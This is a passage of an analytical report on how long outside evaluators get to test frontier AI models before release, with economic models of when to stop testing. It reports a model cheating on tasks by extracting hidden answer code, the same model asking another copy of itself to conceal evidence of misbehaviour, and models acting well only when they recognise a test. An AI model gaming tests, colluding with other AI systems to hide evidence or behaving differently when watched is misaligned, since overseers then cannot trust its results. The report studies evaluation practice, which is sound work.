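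### The known periods

Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that external evaluators had one week with each of two models Anthropic released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say in a footnote that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. One week is a quarter of the 28 days that METR had with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same year.

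Other evaluators describe their access without giving dates. In late 2024, the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes (AISI), as both were then called, jointly tested OpenAI's o1. They wrote that they had "a limited period of access" before the release but did not say how long it was (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the versions it had received but not when it received them.

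The table lists these cases alongside those from earlier sections. It covers only some evaluations, and a dash marks a detail that the sources named here do not cover.

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release | What the evaluator could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Alignment Research Center | Unknown | Several early versions, without fine-tuning |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | METR, Apollo Research | Apparently none | – |
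| o1 (December 2024) | US AISI, UK AISI | "Limited", length not stated | An early version without all of its safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | One week | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 28 days, or 22 to preliminary results | An early checkpoint at first, the model's written reasoning, assurances from OpenAI |
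| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Not stated | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning |
| Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Six days, four of them business days | – |

Brundage and colleagues provide a rough check on these figures. They wrote in January 2026 that outsiders had only rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch. The group includes staff of METR and Apollo Research and relied on direct experience where nobody had published the facts, so it was well placed to know. Their statement gives an upper limit on the usual access time, but it does little to show whether a typical evaluator had three days or three weeks.

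### What evaluators do with the time

The two government institutes gave an unusually full account of how they used their time with o1. They first ran the tests on a small development set of tasks and checked the results by hand for technical problems that made the model seem less able than it was. They then adjusted their prompts and software and ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they went back to the development set, made more changes and ran everything again before writing up their findings.

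For its hacking tests, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, so a full run took 400 attempts per model. Specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency also read records of the attempts. If a developer's usage limits allowed 100 attempts a day, a full run would take four days, and an evaluator with a week of access could not finish two, even if the repairs between them took no time.

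The repairs were important because the early version of o1 made mistakes when it called software tools and formatted its output. UK AISI had its own set of 47 hacking challenges. Of those at the level of a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% within ten attempts, while the best older model solved 90%. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% and the best older model solved 35%. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests, so o1's lower score on the UK AISI challenges may partly reflect the faults that remained.

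The institutes thought four things would lead to clearer conclusions: more time, greater resources, a wider range of scaffolds, and monitoring of the model in realistic use after release.

Evaluators also lose some, and sometimes much, of the time they are given. Brundage and colleagues list causes such as bugs that appear only hours into a test and very low limits on the number of requests. Developers sometimes update a model during the evaluation, which invalidates the results so far, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded.

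An evaluator with enough time can also check its own tests, as METR did in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR mainly measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty or unfair tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged the difference too small to affect its conclusions, which it could not have known without reading the failed runs.

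Some gaps in evaluations have causes other than short testing periods. METR wanted to compare its own scaffold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's, but said that infrastructure problems, rather than a lack of time, kept it from running both on exactly the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo Research's tests, but according to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo was concerned that this might be because the model recognised that it was being tested. They suggest that the developer's full test reports and transcripts would help evaluators tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test. Without those documents, a second week of testing might have added little.

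### Is there a trend?

The known testing periods in 2025 range from less than a week to four weeks, a spread larger than any visible change from one year to the next. SecureBio had six days with Astra in 2026, about as long as Apollo had with Sonnet 4.5 the year before. By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had seen longer periods in a few recent evaluations, but they wrote that evaluators still generally got days rather than weeks.

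The figures can't be used to rank the companies either. OpenAI gave one evaluator 28 days and another six, while Anthropic's two figures are both about a week. But METR's long software tasks and SecureBio's biology tests may need different amounts of time, so a developer's figures could differ widely even if it gave both evaluators the time they asked for.

Following one evaluator through several models from the same developer would be fairer. METR's evaluations of OpenAI models come closest to allowing this. Nine of the model evaluations listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* cover OpenAI models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. But the length of access to GPT-4 is unknown, METR's reported work on GPT-4o followed the launch, and its post on GPT-5.6 Sol leaves out the dates.

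METR's publication dates are a rough proxy for how long it had to test each model. It published its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 days after Anthropic released the model, and its o1 report 57 days after OpenAI's release. Its reports on o1-preview, in September 2024, and later on GPT-5 both came out on launch day. The dates are therefore weak evidence that METR now gets access earlier. METR may also have tested some models before release and published later. A launch-day report shows that the evaluator finished some work by launch, but not how long it had.

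OpenAI made a more favourable claim about GPT-5.6, describing the testing before general availability as its "most extensive evaluation period yet", with both human red teaming and large-scale automated tests. "Extensive" could refer to the number of tests, the computing power or the number of days. OpenAI also offered a preview before general availability, so part of the period may have come after the first customers got the model. The claim covers OpenAI's whole testing programme, and outside evaluators may have had only a small part of it.

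Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, said in late 2024 that without hard constraints, a company can easily conclude that it must cut testing "a little bit short" to stay in the race (Mint, *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*). He did not claim that a particular developer had done so, and his remark is no substitute for the missing dates.

### What published reports leave out

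All these figures come from evaluations that someone was allowed to make public and chose to. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments but does not name the assessors. Outsiders therefore can't ask those assessors how long they had, and it is usually unclear whether the assessors would be free to answer.

The published record is uneven. METR lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and all 12 concern OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. The list contains no evaluation of a Google, Meta or xAI model. However, xAI has given METR access and free use of its models, and Google and Meta let METR test internal models for a report on the industry's risks in early 2026, according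 to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

Confidentiality agreements limit the record further. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not change its conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator under such an agreement might also have to leave out details of its access.

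These omissions could make the average known testing period either too long or too short. Developers that give outsiders no access never appear, and neither do evaluators who turn down an offer because the time is too short. Counting those cases would lower the average. But evaluators have more reason to mention their time when they didn't have enough of it, so adequate periods may also be missing. Nobody can correct for these gaps without knowing how many cases of each kind there are.

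### More access, but not clearly more days

Researchers classify access by how much of a model an evaluator can see. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights. Researchers don't agree on the exact boundaries. Charnock and colleagues count seeing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box.

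On either scale, METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 than its predecessor, the Alignment Research Center, had to GPT-4. The Center had only early versions of GPT-4. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

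GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an intermediate case. METR read the model's reasoning and received assurances from OpenAI, including that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, had not trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR did not verify these assurances and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

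A developer's assurance that it has shared its best elicitation methods can save an evaluator days of searching for them. However, the evaluator has to trust this assurance, because an evaluator with only a few weeks cannot repeat the developer's research to check it.

Deeper access can also take time to use. An evaluator can start reading a chain of thought on the first day, but permission to fine-tune a model is less useful in a one-week evaluation, because the evaluator has to prepare data, train the model and repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's internals, and that the pilot projects they knew of had included a single staff interview.

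METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why extra testing days may be less useful than extra information. METR detected more cheating than it had with any public model tested on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust. Another week of the same tests would probably have produced more cheating and left the three estimates just as far apart.

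METR's own tests failed, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR was more concerned about later models. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal the evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. If a future model seemed to misbehave much less, though, it might have learned to avoid being caught. METR wrote that the absence of this problem was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because doing so required deep access to the company's internal systems. In that case, more time with the finished model would not be enough.

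### Assessments without a launch date

METR had already started to change its approach in November 2025, when it set out a plan in a progress report to assess each AI company periodically as a whole instead of concentrating on single models (METR, 2025). This approach lets assessors examine models that a company uses only internally, as well as the staff and systems around them.

Early examples were reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Featured Research* dates its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 to 12 March 2026, after the model's release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the automation of AI research, and found that the evidence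 did not adequately support the conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey of how staff used the model.

Reviews like these can be more thorough than a week of pre-launch testing, and the developer can't shorten them by launching earlier. But a review that comes out after the release can affect only what the company does next.

In a separate project, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. The project lasted about as long as METR's access to GPT-5, but no product release depended on its results.

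The longest assessment was METR's at Anthropic, which lasted just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's task was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and test results. The data covered unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* listed three from 2026, the last of which finished training in September or October, while METR was still at work.

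The 11 weeks are not comparable with the periods in the table because METR was studying the company's rate of progress, not whether a particular model was ready for release. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put METR's staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some 15 interviews. At 40 hours a week, that comes to about 1,100 hours. The 50 or so experts who tested GPT-4 worked between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, so the longest assessment of 2026 involved a similar amount of labour to OpenAI's outside red teaming three years earlier.

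METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It also saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae reported that METR had no confidence in that conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. These changes are some of the best available evidence that testing time matters, because METR might have published a view it later abandoned if it had stopped after a week or two. The assessment also shows that 11 weeks with good access can leave a central question open.

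Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Competition can therefore restrict what an evaluator publishes even when it has plenty of time.

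Warnings from a long assessment can also come late. On the same day, 5 November, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. The public learned this 113 days after 15 July, although METR may well have told Anthropic sooner.

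On 15 October, while that assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a more lasting arrangement. It said six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. McCandlish said the 11-week assessment had begun well before this arrangement and was separate from it.

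Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

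METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio's task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Employee-level access should remove much of the delay before METR can begin an evaluation, because its staff no longer have to wait for Anthropic to arrange access before each launch. They may also be able to follow a model from its first internal use. But they could still have only a few days with the final version, because Anthropic decides when to finish a model and when to release it.

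## Which causes would shorten testing, and how could they be told apart?

Stronger competition, better tools, a smaller change from the previous model and cheaper repairs after release could each make a developer stop testing sooner. These causes could shorten testing by the same number of weeks but leave very different numbers of faults in the released model. The rate at which testers were still finding serious faults when they stopped is a better clue to the cause than the number of weeks.

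### A model of when to stop

Software engineers have long studied when to stop testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Okumoto and Goel with the first solution, published in 1980. Their solution balances the cost of continued testing against the added cost of fixing faults after release rather than before.

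An AI developer faces the same trade-off. Suppose its model has R serious faults when testing starts, and each fault still there at release costs the developer L. Each week of delay costs c. Testers find faults at a rate λ, so after t weeks they can expect R·exp(−λt) faults to remain. If λ is 0.1, they find just under a tenth of the remaining faults each week. The developer's total expected cost is

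C(t) = c·t + R·L·exp(−λt)

The first term is the cost of delay, which grows every week. The second is the expected loss from the faults that remain, which shrinks. At any moment, a little more testing costs c per week and saves λRL·exp(−λt) per week. Setting the two equal gives the best testing time,

t* = (1/λ) · ln(λRL/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting this time back into the second term gives a remaining expected loss of c/λ. Both results hold only if λRL is greater than c, which means that testing saves more than it costs at the start. Otherwise the developer does best to release at once. Okumoto and Goel's formula is the same, with L as the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before.

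The following numbers are invented. A model starts with 20 serious faults, each of which would cost the developer $50 million, so RL is $1,000 million. A week's delay costs $10 million, and λ is 0.1. The developer should test for 23 weeks, after which it can expect to have found 18 faults and to release the other two, which would cost it $100 million. The table shows what happens if one number changes and the others stay the same.

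| What changes | New value | Weeks of testing | Faults found | Faults released | Developer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 23 | 18 | 2 | $100 million |
| Stronger competition | c rises to $50 million | 6.9 | 10 | 10 | $500 million |
| Better tools | λ rises to 0.59 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 0.3 | $17 million |
| Smaller step in capability | R falls to 4 | 6.9 | 2 | 2 | $100 million |
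| Cheaper repairs | L falls to $10 million | 6.9 | 10 | 10 | $100 million |

Each of the four changes cuts testing to 6.9 weeks, but the developer releases a model with 10 serious faults in two cases and probably with none in another.

The smaller step represents an update to a model the developer has already tested, so there are fewer new faults to look for. A bigger step lengthens the best testing time. If a more capable model doubled RL to $2,000 million, the best time would rise from 23 weeks to 30. So if each new model is more dangerous than the last, even a constant testing time needs explaining.

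Several changes can also happen at once. If delay costs $50 million a week and λ is 0.59, the developer tests for 4.2 weeks and its remaining loss is about $85 million, less than the original $100 million. The developer could truthfully say that its testing had become more effective, and its critics could also be right that competition had made testing worse. Without the higher cost of delay, the developer would have tested for 6.9 weeks and left a loss of $17 million.

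### Repairs after release

Cheaper repairs are easy to overlook as a cause of shorter testing because the developer's own expected loss stays at $100 million. The developer releases five times as many faults, but each costs it a fifth as much.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) studied this choice for ordinary software in *Sell First, Fix Later*. In the published version (2006), a vendor has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market is larger, because writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a hundred million do. Even so, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The 2003 working paper adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more then releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first and more investment in patches. For ordinary software, competition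 can therefore shorten testing and still leave that firm's customers better off, because they can use the product sooner and get better support.

This is less clearly true of frontier models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, which makes repairs cheap. But *Patching the Cloud*, a research note on software that vendors run for their customers, points out that these vendors also bear more of the cost of defects than vendors whose customers run the software themselves. Hosting could therefore raise or lower L. A patch also can't undo a crime already committed with the model's help, and a developer can't recall weights that it has published or a thief has copied. A developer that considered this would test longest for the faults it couldn't repair later.

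Some of the missing testing may also have taken place after the launch. Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy (2016), in *Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects*, write that companies commonly release software early and keep testing until they are satisfied with its reliability. A developer that tested for seven weeks before release and 16 afterwards would have done as much testing as before, but its users would have been exposed to the faults that the later tests found.

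### When better tools lengthen testing

Better tools find the same faults in less time, which shortens testing. They also make each extra week more productive, which is a reason to continue. Differentiating the formula for t* with respect to λ gives

(1 − ln(λRL/c)) / λ²

This is positive when λRL/c is below e (about 2.72), so in that range a small improvement in tools lengthens the best testing time.

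If delay costs $90 million a week in the original example, testing is barely worthwhile and the developer stops after about one week. If new tools then double λ to 0.2, the developer tests for four weeks. Even better tools eventually shorten testing again, but at a λ of 0.59 it still lasts just over three weeks.

Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy describe a similar result from earlier research, in which tools that found more additional faults made the best release date later and lowered total cost. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which a company without competitors can release an AI system now or test it for one period first. Release shows for certain whether the system is safe, while testing catches an unsafe system only some of the time. If the company values both periods equally and its tests catch fewer than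 half of unsafe systems, it never tests, and either releases the system at once or not at all.

Developers in a close race lose a lot by delaying a release, so they are the most likely to test for longer when their tools improve a little. The claim that automation shortened a company's tests is therefore more plausible if the tools improved a lot, or if the company's testing was already worth much more than the delay it caused.

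### Where the cost of delay comes from

So far c has been a fixed number, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much each team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

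If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At these levels the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety further, because the extra risk outweighs the chance of winning.

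Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous, because teams cut safety most when they know their capabilities are close. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

If this theory applies to testing, the leader should test longer when its lead grows and less when the runner-up catches up, even if the tools and models stay the same. GPT-4's long development period and wide lead fit that prediction, but they are only one case.

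The race in the model happens once, and the winner takes everything. AI companies compete over many releases, and the second-best company still has customers, so the pressure on any one release is probably weaker. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that a one-off race also leaves out whether companies can observe and respond to their rivals' actions. In their model, two companies keep advancing a technology that might destroy both, until each decides to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out only after a long enough delay, both may continue until the technology destroys them. Information about a rival's restraint can therefore reduce the danger, even if information about its capability increases it. Their model is about how far to develop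 a technology, not how long to test it, but a company would plausibly also be more willing to delay a launch if it could see its rivals delaying theirs.

Competition can even make companies wait. In Choi and colleagues' model of two companies, the first to release keeps a larger share of the market, but the second can learn from the first's experience if their systems are likely to have the same faults. When tests are imprecise, each company may wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first. In other cases, both rush only because each expects the other to, and both would wait if they had different expectations. A rumour about a rival's plans could therefore raise or lower race pressure.

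*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make the result more or less dangerous depending on the size of the market.

### What the simple model leaves out

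The developer in the worked example counts only its own losses. *Residual risk*, the expected harm from faults that testing has not found or fixed by release, also includes harm to everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If each fault in the example also does $200 million of damage to outsiders, the best testing time with that damage included is 39 weeks. A developer that stops after 23 weeks therefore tests too little, even without a rival.

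But delay also harms outsiders who would have benefited from the model. If each week's delay also costs customers $40 million, 23 weeks is right for everyone. Choi and colleagues similarly show that a company without competitors releases at the right time if the harm to others, relative to its own liability, equals the benefit to others, relative to its own profit.

A race upsets this balance because part of the developer's cost of delay is business that a rival gains. The developer's c may rise from $10 million to $50 million while the cost to society hardly changes. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, similarly divides the damage from early release into a part that arises even without rivals, because the company ignores harm to others, and a part that arises because each company wants to launch first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard,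 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates these two effects for the pace of development, along with a third, the company's preference for earlier profits. So even if a company is shown to have tested too little, competition may not be the reason.

To use the formula, the developer also has to estimate λ, R and L while testing is under way. Nagaraju and Fiondella tried Okumoto and Goel's rule on records of 397 faults from a software project, updating the estimates as each batch of data came in. A team following the rule would have released after 30,500 units of testing time, but in hindsight the lowest-cost release time was 79,397 units. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost 21% more than the minimum, and waiting until 51,000 would have brought the excess below 1%. This is one data set, and Nagaraju and Fiondella had to assume that the project contained no undiscovered faults, but it shows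 that a team can stop far too early without any pressure from rivals.

A developer also loses little by stopping testing a few weeks too early. In the original example, stopping after 18 weeks instead of 23 raises the developer's total cost by less than 5%, from $330 million to $345 million, but raises the loss from released faults by about 65%. Something as minor as a conference date could therefore shorten testing by weeks.

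The model treats all faults as equally easy to find and equally serious. Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy point out that the rate of discovery changes during a project, and that a few faults in the most heavily used parts of a program can cause more failures than many elsewhere. They also note that fixing a fault takes time. For an AI model, the fix may involve further training, which can create new faults.

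A shortage of testers may also shorten testing. If the same team has to start on the next model in ten weeks, it can't spend 23 weeks on this one without delaying the next. That gives even a company with no rivals a reason to shorten testing. Outside evaluators have the same difficulty when several developers want them at once, and their availability may affect testing time more than any calculation about faults.

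Finally, testing can't reveal every fault. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) presents a model in which tests have a good chance of exposing an AI system with harmful aims as long as the system can't tell testing from real use. If it can, it may behave well until release. Suppose that 16 of the 20 faults in the example are hidden in this way, and the developer knows that it can find only the other four. It should again stop after 6.9 weeks, having found two. But it then releases the system with 18 faults, at an expected loss of $900 million. The number of weeks and the number of faults found are the same as in the harmless case of a smaller step in capability.

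### Observations that would separate the causes

At the best stopping time, testers should be finding c/L serious faults a week, because the benefit of finding another week's faults then equals the loss from another week's delay. In the original example, that is one fault every five weeks. Better tools, a smaller step in capability or an increase in hidden faults would leave this rate unchanged, because none of them changes c or L. Stronger competition or cheaper repairs would raise it to one fault a week.

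A record of when testers found each serious fault would be more informative than the length of the test. If discoveries had almost stopped before release, more time for the same tests would have found little else. If testers were still finding faults steadily, the developer either had a pressing reason to launch or expected to fix the rest later. Complaints from staff, such as those about GPT-4o, suggest that staff expected to find more faults, but don't show when the known faults were found.

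The table adds observations that would help to tell the causes apart, with a reason for caution about each.

| Observation | Cause it would support | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| New tools find an older model's known faults much faster than the old tools did | Better tools | Engineers may have designed the tools around those faults |
| Minor updates get short tests, while major new models still get long ones | Smaller steps in capability | A developer may call a large change minor |
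| The developer delays launches for faults that it can't repair later, but not for others | Cheaper repairs | Irreparable faults may also be the most serious |
| Users meet serious faults of a kind that no test had shown | Hidden faults | A model with more users will reveal more faults |
| The developer brings a launch forward after a rival's announcement and cuts testing to fit | Stronger competition | Both companies may be responding to the same event |

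The last observation would be the most direct evidence of race pressure, but it requires knowing when managers first set the launch day, when they changed it, and when they learned of the rival's plans. Companies rarely publish these dates. Qi suggests that race models can also be tested on public data, for example by checking whether launch dates cluster and how the gaps between releases relate to jumps in capability. Clustering alone would be weak evidence, since companies that receive the same new chips in the same months may finish their models at about the same time.

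Changes in testing time when competition eases would better distinguish race pressure from automation, because better tools would still save time after a rival fell behind. If a developer's lead grew and it returned to longer tests on models that were similarly difficult to test, competition would be a likelier explanation for the earlier short tests than automation. If its tests stayed short and its testers were finding almost nothing by the end, its claim that better tools had saved the time would be more believable.

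## Do better tools make short tests as thorough as long ones?

Better tools let testers run an existing test in hours instead of weeks, and repeat it far more often. They help much less with inventing a test for a new danger, checking whether a high score is genuine, or studying what people can do with a model's help. A short test with good tools can be as thorough as a long one if the model resembles its predecessors and scores well below any worrying level, but testers still need the slow methods when a model scores near that level.

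### The case for short tests

Much of testing is repetition. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations of a certain kind. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

which reaches 95% at about 600 conversations. A person who holds and reads 20 conversations a day would need six weeks. One program can play the user while another reads the answers, and together they could finish overnight. For this fault, a night of automated testing is as good as six weeks of manual work, provided the second program recognises dangerous advice when it appears.

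Developers already run tests on this scale. For Claude Opus 4.6's February 2026 system card, Anthropic ran 89 programming tasks 15 times each, with every attempt in its own isolated environment. If each of those 1,335 attempts took an hour, running them one after another would take 56 days, while running 100 at once would take 14 hours. Anthropic also ran another set of 500 programming problems 25 times, for 12,500 attempts, and averaged the results. These tests measure ordinary abilities, but the same method works for dangerous ones.

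Testers can also start before training ends. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6, including "helpful-only" versions, which lack safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. Some checkpoints did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or working alone. Anthropic used the highest score from any checkpoint in its final assessment, so a worrying early result counted even if the released version scored lower. After months of such tests, a few days with the final version may be enough to check for surprises.

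Some testing work carries over from one model to another. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and that the catastrophic risk from releasing it remained low. If a developer has already studied a stronger model and built safeguards for it, testers mainly need to establish that the new one is weaker.

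AI systems now also do some of the testers' work. Anthropic used an automated audit to score Opus 4.6 for misaligned behaviour, and described its safety tests as the most comprehensive for any model. In its February progress report, METR (2026) listed automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as a method it might use to study how much AI speeds up research. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, are also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Staff may have given the agents different tasks over those months, which makes the trend less certain.

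### OpenAI's rules for frequent releases

In April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 had less than a week to test it, OpenAI published new safety rules that relied on automation. These rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguish two kinds of capability test. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests of abilities that approximate a dangerous one, such as answering questions about the steps in making a biological weapon. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. *Deep dives* are slower investigations, such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators.

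OpenAI must run the automated tests on every model that the rules cover before releasing it. If no score crosses its threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may either ask for a deep dive or conclude that the model needs no further investigation, so a model can satisfy the rules on capabilities with automated tests alone. OpenAI also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model that stayed below its "High" threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

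OpenAI told the Financial Times that it needed less time because its tests had become more efficient. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of the new rules, says that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that it had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence". In this account, the frequent releases came first and OpenAI automated its tests in response. Automation would then explain how OpenAI coped with having less time for each model, but not why it had less time. OpenAI did not mention rivals when explaining the faster cadence, and it did not say how many days automation had saved.

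A separate clause on safeguards lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this condition is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competitors' conduct to affect its own, but it concerns the strength of safeguards and does not give OpenAI permission to shorten tests.

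The new rules also removed persuasion from the categories OpenAI must test, on the grounds that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testing persuasion requires slow studies of people, such as the two-part survey for GPT-4o, so dropping it reduces total testing time even if the remaining tests take as long as before.

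### What tools leave slow

Faster runs shorten only the part of testing spent on runs. Suppose an outside evaluator needs 20 working days to test a new kind of model, and new tools make the runs ten times faster and halve the time for checking results. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Old tools, new kind of model | New tools, new kind of model | New tools, familiar model |
|---|---|---|---|
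| Designing and adapting tests | 8 days | 8 days | 1 day |
| Running them | 8 days | 0.8 days | 0.8 days |
| Checking the results | 4 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 20 days | 10.8 days | 3.8 days |

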